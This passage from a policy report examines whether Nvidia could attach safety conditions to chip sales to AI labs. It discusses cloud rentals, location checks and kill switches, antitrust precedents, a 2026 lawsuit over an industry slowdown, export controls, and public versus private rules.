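The term would also have to cover arrangements other than rental. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of cloud companies should include computing that a company supplies to its own AI division, since otherwise a lab could escape the rules by calling its use internal. That would matter for xAI, which is now part of the company that owns its data centers. Cloud companies also run finished models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. A lab short of chips could let cloud companies serve more of its customers and use its own chips for training.

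Big rentals are hard to keep secret. Anthropic disclosed the SpaceX deals in its prospectus, and CoreWeave's accounts showed that two customers, which Epoch AI took to be Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied 45% and 20% of its revenue in early 2026. But a private cloud company publishes no such accounts. If a lab rented through an affiliate with an unfamiliar name, the cloud company could see that someone was training a large model but not know who would own it. Heim and colleagues also list evasion among the unsolved problems, because a customer can disguise one kind of work as another.

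### What a lab still needs from Nvidia

A lab with plenty of old chips still has reasons to stay on good terms with Nvidia, the most important being access to the next generation. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 and its share of the server equipment draw 1,453 watts, while a newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much computing. A 1-gigawatt data center can therefore hold about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 1.2 million H100s. Power is scarce, so a lab that could not upgrade would fall behind at every site it rented, even if it kept all its old machines.

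Large clusters also need repairs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, and GPU problems caused more than half of them. A restart could fix most of these, but some GPUs fail permanently. A lab or its cloud company can keep spares and take parts from retired servers, which would probably last six months without Nvidia, but the fleet would shrink over several years.

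Software gives Nvidia less leverage. GPUs keep running on old drivers, and updates would mainly improve performance, support newer programs and fix security flaws. Nvidia also offers tools for diagnosing faults and scheduling work, but large labs can write their own.

Withholding security fixes would be a bad way to enforce a safety condition. It would make the lab's models easier to steal, which is one of the things the condition is supposed to prevent. The cloud company usually installs the fixes, so withholding them would make its other tenants less secure too.

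Nvidia's leverage over a lab it refused to supply would therefore be weakest in the first few months and grow over the next two or three years. The lab could use that time to move to other chips.

### Location checks and remote limits

Features built into the chips could let Nvidia keep some of the control it now loses on delivery. A location check uses the time a chip takes to reply to a message to estimate where the chip is. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometers from the server that sent it. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to stop another machine from replying in its place.

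A location check would help Nvidia find chips that a buyer had smuggled or moved to another site. It would not have detected the change of tenant at Colossus 1, because the GPUs stayed in Memphis. Nvidia also cannot use it to find out whether a lab has tested its model.

A remote limit could affect more of a lab's chips. Each chip might need a digital license that expires every few months, and without a new one it would slow down or not work in a large cluster. In the example above, Nvidia could have affected the lab's existing 2 million H100-equivalents as well as the missing order. But Nvidia would have to build the limit into the chips before selling them. If it had done so for every chip from January, a lab whose computing grew fourfold a year would have the limit on about three-quarters of its computing by the following January.

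Nvidia has firmly rejected this idea. In early August 2025, Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, and American politicians were considering requiring such features. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in a blog post, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, said that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

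The post mainly argues that any built-in switch is a single point of failure. An attacker who stole the keys or broke into the licensing system could disable a huge number of GPUs at once, including those used by hospitals and air-traffic systems. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Reber also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with it, and the built-in access made users distrust it.

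Supporters of limits have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Much of the post concerns secret controls, and a lab that had agreed to a license in its contract would know about it. Nvidia could leave the feature out of medical scanners and game consoles and put it only in racks for large clusters. A license that expired gradually would give engineers time to fix a mistake, and Nvidia could require several organizations to approve a shutdown. Some American car lenders do install devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments.

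But disclosure doesn't make the keys harder to steal. A switch that could stop a frontier training run would be a valuable target for a foreign government, and a false alarm could shut down a cluster that costs billions of dollars a year to rent. Nvidia's objection to remote limits is serious, but it is much weaker against location checks, because a chip that fails a check can keep working while someone investigates.

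Nvidia has taken a small step toward location checks. By December 2025 it had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Customers would choose whether to install it. The Decoder reported that the software would come first to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, and that Nvidia described it as a service for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet of chips.

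Nvidia announced that service the same month. It shows data center operators how heavily their GPUs are being used, how much power they draw and whether the GPUs' settings match. The software only reads this information and cannot change how a GPU works. Nvidia repeated in the announcement that its GPUs have no tracking hardware or kill switches, and it does not appear to have changed that position in 2026.

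TechSpot doubted that an optional tool would be much of a check, since a smuggler would not install it. But a lab that wants more chips from Nvidia would have a reason to install it if Nvidia made the software a condition of the sale. Nvidia could do this within its own rule that monitoring needs the customer's knowledge and consent. The software's readings would help an evaluator judge whether the lab had declared all of its large training runs on those chips, but they would not show what the lab was training or cover any of its TPUs.

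As a possible next step, Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might eventually let a lab prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model. Confidential computing protects data from the machine's owner while a program runs. Nvidia's GPUs already have some of these features, and the location software uses them. Proving that a test took place would need further research, and the lab would still have to cooperate.

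## Whether competition law would allow it, and what governments could require

A safety condition would be much harder to escape if Nvidia made cloud companies apply it to every Nvidia chip they own, or if AMD and Broadcom adopted the same terms. Either step would interest competition authorities, which already want to know whether Nvidia allocates chips to reward some buyers and punish others.

### What the authorities have examined

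Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies. Officials were concerned that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalized buyers that did not use its AI chips exclusively. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena. It said it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever was best for them.

Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip startup Groq, had made a similar accusation to The Wall Street Journal earlier that year. He said buyers feared that Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a rival. But Ross was selling chips himself, and buyers could have feared delays that never happened. No large customer is known to have shown that Nvidia delayed its order for this reason. Ross now works for Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives in December 2025.

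The Justice Department's inquiry began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote in late October that it covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the same Reuters report, adds that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations in return for buying its networking equipment and Groq processors. Lawyers call this tying, which means making the sale of one product depend on the purchase of another. If Nvidia did this, it already attaches conditions to scarce chips, though for commercial reasons.

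Officials are also examining several of Nvidia's deals. They want to know whether Nvidia structured the Groq license to avoid a merger review, and they have sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters put the deal at $17 billion, while Stan put it at $20 billion. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system promoting innovation. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models. Officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", Stan reported. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

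The department has not announced a lawsuit over any of this, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) confirmed that the antitrust reviews were still under way on 25 November, after Huang's return.

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority warned that the industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software and said that Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave raised concerns. It also noted that chip suppliers might restrict supply or discriminate between customers. The opinion covered the whole industry and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. Reuters reported soon afterward that the authority was preparing charges. The investigation was still open in late October 2026, according to Stan.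 France can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which would be more than $20 billion based on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 sales.

China's regulator opened a case in December 2024 over Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment for large clusters. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the terms on which China had approved the purchase, but did not say which terms. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. The regulator has apparently neither fined Nvidia nor published a final decision.

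### When a dominant supplier may refuse to sell

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may announce its terms in advance and refuse to sell to anyone who does not follow them, if it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court confirmed that even a monopolist seldom has to do business with its rivals.

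The exceptions mostly involve a refusal that protects a monopoly. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper that reached almost every household in an Ohio town refused advertisers who also bought time on a new radio station. The Court ruled against the newspaper. Nvidia would be in a similar position if it withheld chips from a lab because the lab had bought from AMD. Withholding them because the lab had skipped a safety test would not hurt AMD, and might lead the lab to buy from AMD instead.

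In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales without a convincing business reason. Nvidia could defend a refusal to sell more easily, because it would have a stated reason and would lose few sales during a shortage.

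European law is stricter with dominant companies. In *United Brands* (1978), the company behind Chiquita bananas stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had joined an advertising campaign for Dole, a rival brand. The Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier may not cut off a long-standing customer that places ordinary orders, and that even a justified response must be proportionate. European law also bars dominant companies from giving comparable customers different terms that put some of them at a competitive disadvantage.

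During the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, BP cut its deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyers' group, by much more than its deliveries to regular customers. The European Commission called this an abuse, but the Court of Justice overturned the decision in 1978 because ABG had been only an occasional customer. A supplier may therefore put regular customers first during a shortage. This would help Nvidia if it refused a newcomer, but not much if it refused a lab whose cloud providers had ordered from Nvidia for years.

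*Hilti* (1991) is the most awkward precedent for a safety condition. Hilti, a nail gun maker, made it harder for customers to buy cartridges for its guns if they wanted to use other companies' nails. It argued that those nails were dangerous, though it had not complained to the authorities about them. The court held that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous, because public authorities exist to do that.

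Nvidia could answer that Hilti was protecting sales of its own nails, whereas Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and has no frontier model to protect. This answer will weaken if Nvidia moves further into models. It is buying Hugging Face, and Stan reported that it was also discussing taking over Reflection AI, which makes open models, or investing more in it. A European court might also ask why Nvidia had not left the matter to the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. Nvidia could more easily defend a condition that repeated the Act's requirements than one that went beyond them.

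All of this assumes that Nvidia is dominant, which depends on what counts as the market. Analysts commonly put its share of data center GPUs above 80%, but the share is smaller if the market includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. On the estimates given earlier, Nvidia supplied about 63% of the computing power at five leading labs at the end of 2025, counting chips in use rather than sales. European courts presume dominance at a lasting share of 50%, while American courts usually require a share closer to two-thirds, so Nvidia would have a better chance of showing that it isn't dominant in the United States.

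### Three versions of the condition

The legal risk depends heavily on who has to accept the terms and who agrees to impose them. The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on the cases above and below.

| Version | Risk in the United States | Risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia publishes the same terms for every large buyer | Low | Moderate |
| Nvidia imposes terms on one lab in which it holds no shares | Low to moderate | High |
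| Nvidia agrees on terms with rival suppliers, or with labs | High | High |

Published terms for every large buyer are close to what *Colgate* allows. In Europe, Nvidia would have to show that the terms serve a real purpose and go no further than necessary. It would help to have an outside evaluator, a right to dispute the result, and the same terms for labs whether they train on Nvidia's chips or someone else's. Looser safety terms for labs that used only Nvidia's chips would ruin the defense.

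Published terms would reach the most chips if they barred cloud companies from renting even their old chips to a lab that had refused the terms. This would also be the riskiest form of published terms under competition law, because Nvidia would be dictating whom its customers may serve. American courts weigh the harm and benefit of such restrictions case by case. European regulators are more suspicious of them, and Nvidia's market share is too high for the exemption that covers many ordinary supply contracts.

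Imposing terms on only one lab would look like discrimination, especially if Nvidia owns part of that lab's competitors and asks nothing of them. Nvidia's known stakes are small, so they give it only a weak reason to hurt the rivals of companies it partly owns, but it would still have to explain why it had chosen this lab. Google DeepMind and Meta are the largest labs in which Nvidia has announced no stake, and both of their parent companies design AI chips. Refusing to sell to either would therefore affect a company that competes with Nvidia in chips, and American law is strictest about refusals that affect a competitor.

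A joint agreement is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge of the three. American and European law both treat agreements between competitors separately from the conduct of a single company, so a plaintiff would not have to prove that Nvidia was dominant. If Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all agreed not to supply a lab that failed a test, the lab would have almost no other suppliers. That would make the agreement effective, but a court would probably call it a boycott for the same reason.

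Good intentions do little to defend an agreement among competitors. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and held that the copying, even if illegal, did not excuse the boycott. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought cheap work would make buildings unsafe. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, which it regarded as a question for Congress.

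Competitors may still develop technical standards together, if the process is open and they don't use it to shut anyone out. Chip companies could probably help write a common safety test, but each would have to decide alone whether to require it.

Nvidia could also create an agreement between labs without meaning to. A lab might refuse to sign unless its competitors signed as well, and Nvidia would be tempted to promise each one that the others would. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs and assured each that its rivals would do the same. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the retailer had organized a boycott among the toy makers. Nvidia would be safer if it published its terms, gave every lab the same deadline and told none of them what the others had decided.

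### The lawsuit over the AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California over an alleged agreement on safety. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less.

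The plaintiffs rely mostly on public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which the signatories, senior employees at several labs, described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

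Plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, not merely that four executives held the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to offer facts suggesting an agreement, because competitors often act alike for their own reasons. A public proposal followed by three public acceptances is better evidence than the *Twombly* plaintiffs had. But none of the four companies seems to have promised a date, a limit on computing or anything else that a court could compare with what it did.

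A joint safety condition would give Nvidia a signed document that named the companies and specified which training runs had to wait. This case may lack that kind of evidence. Nvidia is not a defendant, but it holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and it could look like the organizer if all three accepted identical terms after talking to it.

The damages could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint condition delayed new models by six months, and a jury decided that the delay made 50 million subscriptions at $20 a month worth 5% less. The loss would be $300 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $900 million. Each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount. That is more than twice the $0.4 billion that Nvidia was earlier estimated to lose if it refused chips, during a shortage, to a lab in which it had no stake.

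The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies choosing, in the complaint's words, to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their theory would therefore not cover a condition that Nvidia set alone or one that a government imposed.

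Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in the essay, suggesting that the government mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The president would first have to find a threat to national defense. Companies used such agreements to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

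### Terms that governments have already set

China has set terms for Nvidia's sales before, as a condition of approving its purchase of Mellanox in April 2020. Nvidia had to keep supplying China with GPUs and Mellanox equipment on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It could not make customers buy the two together, or give worse prices or service to those who bought only one. Its GPUs also had to keep working with other companies' networking equipment. Nvidia could ask to be released from these conditions only after six years.

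China could demand all this because Nvidia needed its permission for the merger. The Hugging Face purchase gives American officials a similar chance to set conditions, but a merger condition normally has to address harm that the merger itself would cause, and a duty to test other companies' frontier models would be hard to justify on that ground. The Mellanox terms also conflict with a safety condition, because they require Nvidia to sell. A Chinese lab that lost its chips after failing an American evaluator's test would have had a good complaint.

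The United States soon made the Mellanox terms difficult to keep. From late August 2022 Nvidia needed a US license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, while the Chinese government was telling it to supply that market.

Export licenses are the closest thing governments now have to a condition on chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and its total shipments to China may not exceed half of what it sells in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer needs procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use. The department could add a term about model testing or security in much the same way. But most frontier training takes place in the United States, and training a model there requires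 no export license.

The older rules left a gap because a Chinese lab could rent Nvidia's chips in a foreign data center without importing any. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear power over such access. A rule that took effect on 19 November already covers some of this access without the Act. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule depends on who uses the chips as well as who buys them, and use is the hardest thing to control through a private safety condition.

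The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December. Nvidia opposed the act, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries and that the act would restrict competition worldwide. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported it. Both companies buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips and would have gained priority over buyers in the restricted countries.

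The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Companies would also have to report chips that ended up in unauthorized locations. Nvidia has developed optional location software but rejects kill switches and other built-in controls. Because the same production lines supply American and foreign customers, an export rule might in practice put location verification in every chip.

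Both bills were still pending in early December 2026. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were then seeking Trump's approval to add stricter chip controls to the next defense bill. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Neither bill would require a lab to test a model.

### A public rule or a private clause

A legislature has a much better claim than Nvidia to decide what level of risk the public should accept. It can hear from people who will never buy a GPU, and voters can remove its members. A court can strike down a regulator's decision if the regulator ignored the evidence. A lab that Nvidia refused to supply could challenge the refusal only under its contract or competition law. Still, Nvidia could put a clause on risk in its next guarantee within weeks, without needing sixty votes in the Senate.

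Public rules can also cover more than Nvidia's contracts. A law that applied to every training run above a set number of operations would cover training on TPUs and Trainium, on chips that Nvidia delivered years ago, and on clusters that labs rent from one another. A national law would not cover labs abroad. Nvidia's contracts could apply to those that use its chips, although Chinese labs have little reason to accept an American supplier's terms.

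It is harder to say which is more open to abuse. Nvidia could use a safety clause to learn how many rival chips a lab was buying, or enforce it strictly against labs that bought many of them. Nvidia already bargains for exclusivity, as the hardware term in the Ohio contract shows, and the Justice Department is asking whether it has used allocation to get it. An outside evaluator that told Nvidia only whether a lab had passed would remove some of the opportunity for abuse.

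Governments have also used their powers over Nvidia for other purposes. China opened the Mellanox case a week after a new round of American chip controls and announced its preliminary finding during trade talks. According to the White House, it then agreed to drop such cases as part of the truce. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, in return for 15% of the revenue. A lab has little reason to take a safety rule seriously if the government will waive it for money or a trade concession.

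Nvidia may also have influence over the officials who apply the rules. The Commerce Department had been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of sending Nvidia's chips to China. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account of how the inquiry stalled. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior official, and the Justice Department later requested the case and took it over. This account comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and there are no public charges. Reuters reported that Nvidia was not a target of the Justice Department's investigation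 and had given the department documents and interviews.

Huang's return is better documented, and it shows how close the company and the government have become. By Trump's account, he and Vice President Vance told Nvidia's board that the Justice Department had no evidence against Huang, and the board then reinstated him. Todd Blanche, the attorney general who gave them that assurance, also heads the department that is reviewing Nvidia's deals. There is no sign that Trump is directly involved in the antitrust investigation, as 鲍 noted, and it may be entirely independent. But if the White House can help restore a chief executive, it could also quietly ask him to delay chips for a lab it disliked. Nvidia could present the delay as a safety decision, and the lab would find it hard to prove otherwise.

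The use of government power at least attracts public scrutiny. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia after Huang resigned. Lawmakers and states have also questioned whether Nvidia evaded the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. If Nvidia waived a clause in a private contract, people outside the two companies might not know.

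Congress could combine the two approaches. A law could set the computing threshold and the tests, license the evaluators, and forbid any chip company or cloud provider from supplying a large new cluster to a lab without a current certificate. Nvidia would check the certificate much as a pharmacist checks a prescription, without judging the model itself. The law would require the same of AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon, so the companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves.
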